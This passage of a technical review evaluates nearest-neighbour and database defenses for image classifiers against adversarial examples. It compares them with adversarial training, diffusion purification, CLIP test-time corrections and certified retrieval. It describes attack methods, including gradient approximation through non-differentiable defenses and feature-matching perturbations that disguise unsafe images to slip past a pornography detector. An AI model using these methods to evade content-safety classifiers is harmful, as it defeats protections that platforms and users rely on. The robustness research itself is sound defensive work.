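Σ max{ wᵢ (‖g(xᵢ) − g(x + δ)‖² − η²) + κ, 0 } + c‖δ‖²

where δ is the change to the picture, wᵢ is 1 for a wrong-class guide xᵢ and −1 for a right-class one, κ is a tiny margin that prevents ties, and c sets the price of a longer change. Suppose η is 10. Ignoring κ, a wrong-class guide at distance 12 adds 144 − 100 = 44 to the total and stops adding anything once it comes within 10. A right-class guide at distance 8 adds 36 until the picture has moved at least 10 away from it.

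The attack runs several times, starting once from the clean picture and then from nearby examples of other classes, and keeps the smallest change that works. The older attack, from a 2019 paper by the same two researchers, fixed its guides and threshold at the start.

They measured the average length of the change needed to fool each classifier, on 100 digits that it had classified correctly. A longer change means a more robust classifier. For networks without a neighbour search they used the Carlini-Wagner attack:

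| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Older attack | Newer attack | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 98.8% | – | – | 1.40 |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.5% | – | – | 2.83 |
| The defense, plain features | 98.4% | 2.01 | 1.26 | – |
| The defense, adversarially trained features | 96.8% | 2.70 | 2.40 | – |
| Neighbour search on raw pixels, K = 5 | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 | – |

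The defense is 44% harder to fool than the plain network when measured with the older attack but 10% easier when measured with the newer one, so its apparent benefit disappears. The second figure is rough because it compares results from different attacks, each of which gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that would work.

Adversarially trained features help a lot, but the adversarially trained network does better without the search, as it did in the ImageNet experiments of Wu, Goldstein and colleagues. In the last row, fooling a plain search on pixels took a change of 2.19, compared with 1.26 for the defense, which suggests that the learned features are the weak part. Pixel distance works on centred digits but would be a poor guide to the content of photographs.

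Sitawarin and Wagner think their attack is clearly better than those Dubey and colleagues used, so nobody can be sure that the defense improves robustness on ImageNet. But they did not test the defense on ImageNet, and they do not conclude that it must fail there. They also seem to say that they did not tune settings such as the layer and K, although their sentence appears to be missing a word.

Their version differs from the original in several ways. It joins the features of all three convolutional layers of a small network and compresses them to 64 values, while the original takes one late layer of ResNet-50 and keeps 256 values. It searches the MNIST training set and weights the neighbours equally. It has nothing comparable to the original's billion web photographs, which mattered most to that defense's accuracy.

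An earlier result from the same researchers is evidence against simple feature matching as an attack. In their 2019 paper, they tested an attack by Papernot and McDaniel that copies the first-layer features of a single guide image. With each pixel value free to change by up to 0.2, Deep kNN kept 88.9% accuracy under this attack and 17.4% under their own. They argue that copying one image is stricter than necessary, because the attacker only needs most of the neighbours to come from a wrong class. The choice of layer may matter as much, since early features are hard to move with a small change to the image, and the web-scale defense searches features from late layers.

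### Attacks on image search engines

Image search offers a test closer in scale. *ARIA* (Li, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that match a picture found online to the trusted original it came from, so that users can see whether someone has edited it. The attack pushes the picture's features as far as possible from the original's. It is much like PGD-FS but uses the original photograph in place of the 50 neighbours, so it needs no database.

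The search ran on a FAISS index that included 2 million unrelated stock photographs. The attack took 50 steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255 per value, which is a perturbation size of at most about 0.06 for a picture with a root-mean-square value of 0.5. The researchers saved the altered pictures as JPEG files before searching. For edited pictures, these are the shares of searches that found the original:

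| Feature extractor (all ResNet-50) | First place, clean | First place, attacked | Top 100, clean | Top 100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 87.2% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained on ImageNet | 86.3% | 31.2% | 95.0% | 56.1% |
| Earlier model built for this task | 80.1% | 0.0% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| New model, adversarially trained for this task | 91.6% | 85.1% | 93.9% | 89.9% |

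The first row matters most because its extractor is the same kind of network as the defense's. The attacker removed the right photograph from the nearest 100 almost every time without any access to the index. But the defense doesn't need that exact photograph. If it shows a golden retriever, for example, other photographs of golden retrievers may have taken its place. The results don't show what the search returned instead.

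*Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (Tolias, Radenovic and Chum, 2019) describes an attack with a specific target, intended to protect privacy. A user alters a harmless picture, such as a flower, until a search engine returns the results it would have returned for a private picture. The paper states that if the user knows everything about the extractor and reproduces the private picture's features, the search results are identical. In the simplest case, altering a picture took 3.9 seconds on ResNet-18.

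They also tested attackers who don't know every step of the extraction. They scored each search by mean average precision, which is high when relevant photographs come first. In one test on photographs of Paris, they matched the features under one kind of pooling while the engine used R-MAC, the kind in the 50-billion-photograph database. The score fell only from 44.1 for the real query to 42.9 for the disguised one. In another, the engine applied a PCA-based rescaling that the attack had ignored, and the score fell from 47.5 to 47.3. The loss was larger, from 48.0 to 42.9, when the engine also shrank the pictures.

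Keeping the PCA secret would therefore give the web-scale defense little protection, because the attacker can match the 2,048 pooled values that the PCA takes as input. PCA without rescaling never increases distances, so two images are at least as close in the 256 output values as they are in the pooled values.

Most of these disguises had no limit on how much the picture could change, and they worked less well with one. With an average change equivalent to a perturbation size of about 0.10 (again for a root-mean-square value of 0.5), the features reached a cosine similarity of 0.956 with the target's, where 1 is a perfect match. At about 0.06, the similarity was only 0.767. This attack had to work at several image resolutions at once, which is harder, but the result is still a reason to doubt that 0.06 always allows a close copy.

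Keeping the network secret did stop the disguise. When Tolias and colleagues computed the disguise on AlexNet and ResNet-18 together and submitted it to an engine using VGG16, the score on the Paris photographs dropped from 54.0 to 6.6. So it may be better to hide the feature extractor than the photographs. The extractor is also easier to replace after a leak, since a defender can train a new network and recompute the stored features.

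But an unknown network can still misclassify an altered picture that fails to copy a photograph's features on that network. Other networks misclassified an average of 54% of the altered pictures that Sabour and colleagues made using one network, though usually not as the guide's class. Ordinary transferred attacks also somewhat reduced the web-scale defense's accuracy in 2019, and such attacks have improved a great deal since.

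Experiments on text search also suggest that hiding the data does not always hinder an attacker. Li and colleagues, whose planted text features are described in the previous section, found that an attacker using only public queries did better than one with the whole database on six of 14 collections.

### Getting a gradient through the search

A tiny change to the picture usually doesn't change which 50 photographs the neighbour search retrieves, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. Experience with image quilting suggests that this doesn't add robustness, although Zhao and Cho say it does.

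Dubey and colleagues describe quilting, which rebuilds a picture from clean patches, as a nearest-neighbour method. Quilting has no useful gradient, and it picks among suitable patches at random. Guo and colleagues thought the attacker's ignorance of those random choices was particularly important. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around both the lack of a useful gradient and the randomness in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

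They ran the real defense on the image but computed the gradient as if quilting had returned the image unchanged. If q is the quilting step and f is the classifier, this approximates the gradient of f(q(x)) with the gradient of f at q(x). Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. Because the defense is random, they averaged the gradient over several runs.

Guo and colleagues had reported over 60% accuracy for their strongest defenses at a perturbation size of 0.01. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the new attack reduced accuracy at that size to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen class every time. It broke total-variation minimization in the same way. A similar approximation reduced PixelDefend's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from a reported 46% to 9%.

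The shortcut doesn't carry over directly to whole photographs because it assumes that the defense's output looks like its input, pixel for pixel. That is true of a quilted picture, but a neighbour search might return a photograph of a different dog. Applied to a neighbour search, the shortcut gives the gradient of the loss at each neighbour, which the attacker then applies to the suspect picture. This is the odd second term in PGD-PR, so the formula may be deliberate after all.

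In its general form, the method only needs a smooth function that behaves like the search. Sitawarin and Wagner build one from guide images and a threshold. In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a single network layer to imitate the neighbours' vote and took gradients from it. Against a neighbour search on MNIST features, this improved FGSM enough to lower accuracy from 44.5% to 15.3%. Their attacker knew the stored pictures, but one who didn't could presumably train the layer on other pictures of the same kind.

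An attacker who doesn't know which photographs the defender drew could also average over random choices, by drawing many random samples from a public collection and looking for a change that works against most of them. The quilting result doesn't prove that this would succeed, because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner knew exactly how the quilting worked. After an exchange with the defense's designers, they note that it may be stronger against someone who lacks those details.

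## How does it compare with the defenses available today?

Other defenses are still usually compared with adversarial training, whose ImageNet results have improved considerably since 2019. Researchers compare these results on *RobustBench*, a public ranking by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. It tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, most of which use the network's gradients. On ImageNet, the attacks may change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

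### Adversarially trained networks

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports new measurements for many of the ranked networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Eleven of them kept between 38.8% and 53.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best of the eleven has 50 million parameters, about twice as many as ResNet-50, and classified 75.0% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 68.1% for the neighbour search with a billion photographs.

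The highest published figures on ImageNet are around 60%. MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in the features of an already trained network, has a reported score of 59.64%, up from 59.56%. That gain may not be real, because MeanSparse's scores on two other datasets fell below those of the unmodified networks after further testing. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, RobustBench lowered its score from 44.78% to 42.25% after an attack adapted to it, while the same network without MeanSparse scores 42.66%. RobustBench made a similar correction on CIFAR-10, from 75.28% to 73.10%, which is also below the unmodified network's score. *VanillaBench* (2026) puts the top ImageNet result at 64%, but its top CIFAR-10 result is almost ten points below RobustBench's, so its figures are hard to combine with the others.

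None of these numbers can be compared with the 46.2% that Dubey and colleagues reported for their gray-box test, because the attackers worked under different limits. For a picture with a root-mean-square value of 0.5, changing every value by 4/255 gives a perturbation size of 0.031, about half of what the 2019 attacker could use. The 2019 limit also applied to the total length of the perturbation rather than to each value, so an attacker could turn about 45 pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged.

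The attacks differ even more. AutoAttack works directly on the defended network, while the 2019 attacker took ten steps of PGD without knowing that a search would follow. Even 100 steps of PGD are a weaker attack than AutoAttack, and the eleven networks scored 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under PGD. A fairer comparison would use the neighbour search's accuracy against an attacker who knows about it, but Dubey and colleagues published no exact figures for such an attacker.

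RobustBench would probably not accept the neighbour search, since its gradient is usually zero. Croce and colleagues admit only defenses that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimization loop, because defenses that break these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean pictures. According to *VanillaBench*, robust ImageNet networks score 8.5 to 20 points lower on them than ordinary networks of the same design. The neighbour search scored 8 points lower than its own ResNet-50, which is close to the smallest drop among the robust networks. But an adversarially trained network needs no database, and it keeps much of its accuracy against an attacker who knows everything about it.

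### Cleaning the picture with a generator

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, the generative defenses that came before the neighbour search, also try to move a suspect picture back to the image manifold, but they use a generator instead of a database. Training compresses millions of photographs into at most a few gigabytes of weights, and the generator can produce pictures that nobody ever took. Its output can therefore be a clean picture of the same dog, as a true projection would be.

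Diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from photographs, have since replaced the older generators. A defense like DiffPure adds random noise to the suspect picture, then uses the model to remove the noise gradually. This is meant to remove the perturbation along with the noise. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the picture, and the model may then fill in details that belong to another class.

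The noise alone doesn't hide the attack, so the defense works only if the model treats what is left of the perturbation as something that doesn't belong in a photograph. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 per value. Its total length is then about 97, eight times the 11.6 that a perturbation size of 0.06 allows. But the noise spreads over 150,528 directions, and along the perturbation's direction it typically amounts to only 0.25, a forty-sixth of the perturbation's length.

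An attacker can look for perturbations that the model does not remove. Once the random noise is fixed, the cleaned picture changes smoothly with the suspect one, unlike a list of neighbours, so the attacker can compute gradients through the whole process and average them over many draws of the noise. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated PixelDefend with this general kind of attack. DiffPure failed even against OPS, a transferred attack not designed for it. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) also describe cleaning methods as vulnerable to defense-aware attacks and add that these methods often lower accuracy on clean images.

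Generators and databases both give good results against an attacker who ignores the defense, but those results are weak evidence of how well they would work against an attacker who takes it into account. A generator is much easier to store than a database, but it must run many times for each picture.

### Correcting CLIP while it runs

Much of the newer work protects CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing its features with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest caption. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for such a model and can damage its ability to recognize new classes, so several defenses leave the network unchanged and correct its answer for each picture.

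R-TPT, by Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, is a neighbour search in miniature. It makes 64 altered views of the suspect picture, by cropping and similar changes, and compares their features with one another. Each view i gets a reliability score

r_i = (1/K) Σ cos(f_i, f_k)

where f_i is its list of features, the sum runs over the K other views most similar to it, and cos is the cosine similarity. Random changes to a picture tend to weaken a perturbation, so the views cluster together and the attacked original is left as an outlier. R-TPT also adjusts the wording of the captions, in numerical form, to make its predictions for the views more decisive. It then averages these predictions, giving more weight to reliable views. The attacked original ends up with a weight close to zero.

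On ImageNet, R-TPT raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 version of CLIP under attack from 0.1% to 47.7%. Plain averaging over the views reached 40.1%. The neighbour search had a similar accuracy of 46.2%, but R-TPT's attacker could change each value by only 1/255, about an eighth of the average change allowed in 2019. As in 2019, the attack did not account for the defense. Sheng and colleagues computed it on plain CLIP, arguing that real attackers can download the public model but don't know what a company has added to it.

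ATAC works on the features directly. It proceeds as follows:

1. Make five views of the picture: one mirrored, and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction.
2. Compute how far, and in which direction, the features shift from the original to each view.
3. Measure how well the five shifts agree, by averaging their cosine similarity to the mean shift.
4. If the result is above 0.85, assume an attack and move the original's features seven times the mean shift. Otherwise leave them unchanged.

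The reasoning is that the views of a clean picture shift in scattered directions, while those of an attacked picture all shift back towards where it came from. (The printed formula subtracts the other way round, which would move the features further from the views. This is probably a misprint.)

Against ten-step PGD with a limit of 4/255, ATAC averaged 80.9% over 13 datasets. On clean pictures it averaged 60.2%. A defense should not do better under attack, and Su and Balogh looked for the reason. Ordinary PGD uses the correct label to push the features directly away from the correct class. Reversing the push therefore points straight at the right answer, so the attacker has in effect given it away. They tested this with attacks that reveal less about the label, on six of the datasets:

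| Attack | Plain CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| PGD that stops at the first mistake | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| Attack that pushes the features away from the original's, without using the label | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 0.2% | 35.4% |

When they instead let ordinary PGD change each value by half of its whole range, ATAC's accuracy rose to 88.7%.

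Su and Balogh then designed two attacks with full knowledge of ATAC and ran them on a partly different set of six datasets, where ATAC's accuracy under ordinary PGD was 76.7%. One attack tries to keep the shifts from agreeing, so that the correction never starts, and it reduced accuracy to 24.3%. The other makes the shifts agree and steers the corrected features to a wrong class, which reduced accuracy to 7.2%. They call this "nontrivial robustness", and it is better than the 1.3% they measured for TTC, an earlier test-time defense, but it is nine-tenths lower than the accuracy under ordinary PGD.

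This warning is relevant to the 2019 results, which also come from untargeted PGD. The same effect probably didn't inflate those scores, because the neighbour search doesn't reverse the attacker's perturbation and its accuracy under attack never exceeded its clean accuracy. But ATAC shows that a high score against an attacker unaware of the defense can mean little, even when researchers have measured it carefully over many datasets.

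### Making the search features robust

The feature extractor is the weakest part of the web-scale defense, and some recent work addresses it. The most relevant test is in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, because the attacker knew the network but had no copy of the database. The task was to detect pornographic images. The system gave each image the class of its nearest neighbour in a database of 1,500 images, made up of 500 safe, 500 unsafe and 500 borderline ones. To disguise an unsafe image, the attacker moved its features towards those of 16 other images, all safe, by changing each pixel value by up to 8/255. This limit allows perturbations about as large as those in the main 2019 experiments.

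The researchers compared ordinary networks with versions that they had adversarially fine-tuned. These are the shares of pictures that the search still put in the right class:

| Feature extractor | Unsafe, clean | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, clean | Safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| CLIP, adversarially fine-tuned | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |
| DINO | 86.8% | 12.7% | 79.0% | 4.8% |
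| DINO, adversarially fine-tuned | 84.4% | 67.1% | 80.2% | 54.6% |

The rows for ordinary networks weaken the case for relying on a secret database. Sixteen pictures of the right kind were enough to defeat the search almost every time. The collection was tiny and the search used one neighbour instead of 50, so a search over a billion photographs might resist the attack better, but the attacker never relied on the collection being small.

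The fine-tuned networks held up far better, at almost no cost on clean pictures. The method that produced them, called FARE, trains the network φ to minimize

max ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

where φ₀ is the original network and the maximum is over all allowed changes δ. The features of an attacked picture must stay close to those that the original network gave the clean one. The training needs no labels. It may also suit large databases for a practical reason. Since the new features imitate the old ones, a defender might be able to keep an index built with ordinary CLIP and use the new network only for incoming pictures. Nobody seems to have tried this on a web-scale index.

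The same study suggests that a neighbour search could also be used alongside an existing detector. LAION, the group behind the LAION-5B collection, has a detector that caught 99.6% of unsafe images when they were clean but only 28.2% under attack. A system that rejected a picture if either this detector or the robust neighbour search flagged it caught 91.0% under attack. The combined system also raised more false alarms, accepting 89.6% of clean safe pictures, compared with 98.2% for LAION's detector alone.

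All these figures come from particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, give a guarantee instead. They replace the features h(x) with an average over many noisy copies of the picture,

g(x) = average of h(x + z)

where z is random noise with standard deviation σ. The averaged features can change only slowly as the picture changes. Let d be the distance in features from the picture to the nearest stored image of a wrong class, minus the distance to the nearest one of the right class. If the picture's features move by less than d/2, its nearest neighbour still belongs to the right class, by the triangle inequality. For features of length 1, it follows that no change shorter than

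2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + d/8)

can make the search return the wrong class.

This guarantee is far too small for the attacks in the 2019 experiments. Two feature vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so d cannot exceed 2 and the guaranteed length cannot exceed 1.35σ. The largest σ tested was 1, which is noise as strong as the whole range of pixel values. At that σ, the guarantee covers perturbations only up to a length of 1.35, while a perturbation size of 0.06 allows a length of about 11.6. With a more realistic d of 0.5, the guarantee covers lengths only up to about 0.3.

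It is also slow. Estimating the averaged features of one picture took 100,000 noisy copies and about three minutes of GPU time. The stored images need averaged features too, and computing them for a billion images would take one such GPU about 5,700 years. A defender could skip that computation by storing ordinary features, since the proof only needs the incoming picture's features to be stable, but averaged and ordinary features might match poorly. The guarantee covers only the single nearest neighbour, and extending it to K neighbours remains future work.

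Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, find similar images without using feature distances. For each incoming picture, they design a faint pattern and briefly retrain the network's last layer until the network assigns the picture plus the pattern to a new dummy class. They then add the pattern to every stored image and rank the images by how strongly the network assigns them to that class. Images similar to the incoming one should rank highest.

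By their theorem, this ranking is stable under larger changes to the picture than an ordinary search allows. The proof assumes that the dummy class leads all others by a margin γ, and that no output of the network changes by more than L times the length of a change to the picture. The patterned picture then stays in the dummy class for any change of length up to γ/2L. The proof is sound, but it holds the retrained network fixed. It doesn't cover a real attacker, who alters the picture before the retraining, because that would produce a different network and possibly a different ranking.

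The experiments support this reading. The method handled changes in brightness and random noise better than ordinary search did, but Ghosh and colleagues report that both it and the ordinary methods failed to retrieve the right neighbours under adversarial perturbations. It would also be unusable at web scale, because it runs every stored image through the network again for each query. At an assumed 1,000 images a second, a single query over a billion photographs would take more than 11 days.

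### What a database adds, and what it costs

A database lets people inspect the evidence for an answer. If the defense calls a teapot a golden retriever, its operator can look at the 50 photographs behind the decision, with their stored predictions, and perhaps find a group of planted copies or a photograph that ResNet-50 got badly wrong. Neither an adversarially trained network nor a diffusion model offers anything so direct. Inspection helps less against an attacker who has copied another photograph's features, because the search then returns 50 ordinary teapots, and the operator would have to compare them with the suspect picture to see that something is wrong.

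The operator can also correct the system by adding or deleting photographs, without training anything, whereas a lasting correction to an adversarially trained network usually requires more training. But adding a class to the 2019 design requires a new classifier and new predictions for the whole database, because its stored predictions come from a classifier with 1,000 fixed classes. A labeled database avoids this, as Geirhos and colleagues showed when they added 64 classes. CLIP makes adding a class even easier, since it only takes a new caption.

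Searching a large index takes milliseconds, so a database defense is fast enough. For comparison, Su and Balogh measured about 4 milliseconds per picture for plain CLIP, 18 for ATAC and more than 900 for R-TPT. The burden is building and maintaining the database. For a billion photographs, the features and softmax vectors take up about 5 terabytes, while the weights of the 50-million-parameter network that kept 53.6% accuracy under AutoAttack would fit in 0.2 gigabytes. The owner must also keep outsiders from copying the database and watch for planted pictures.
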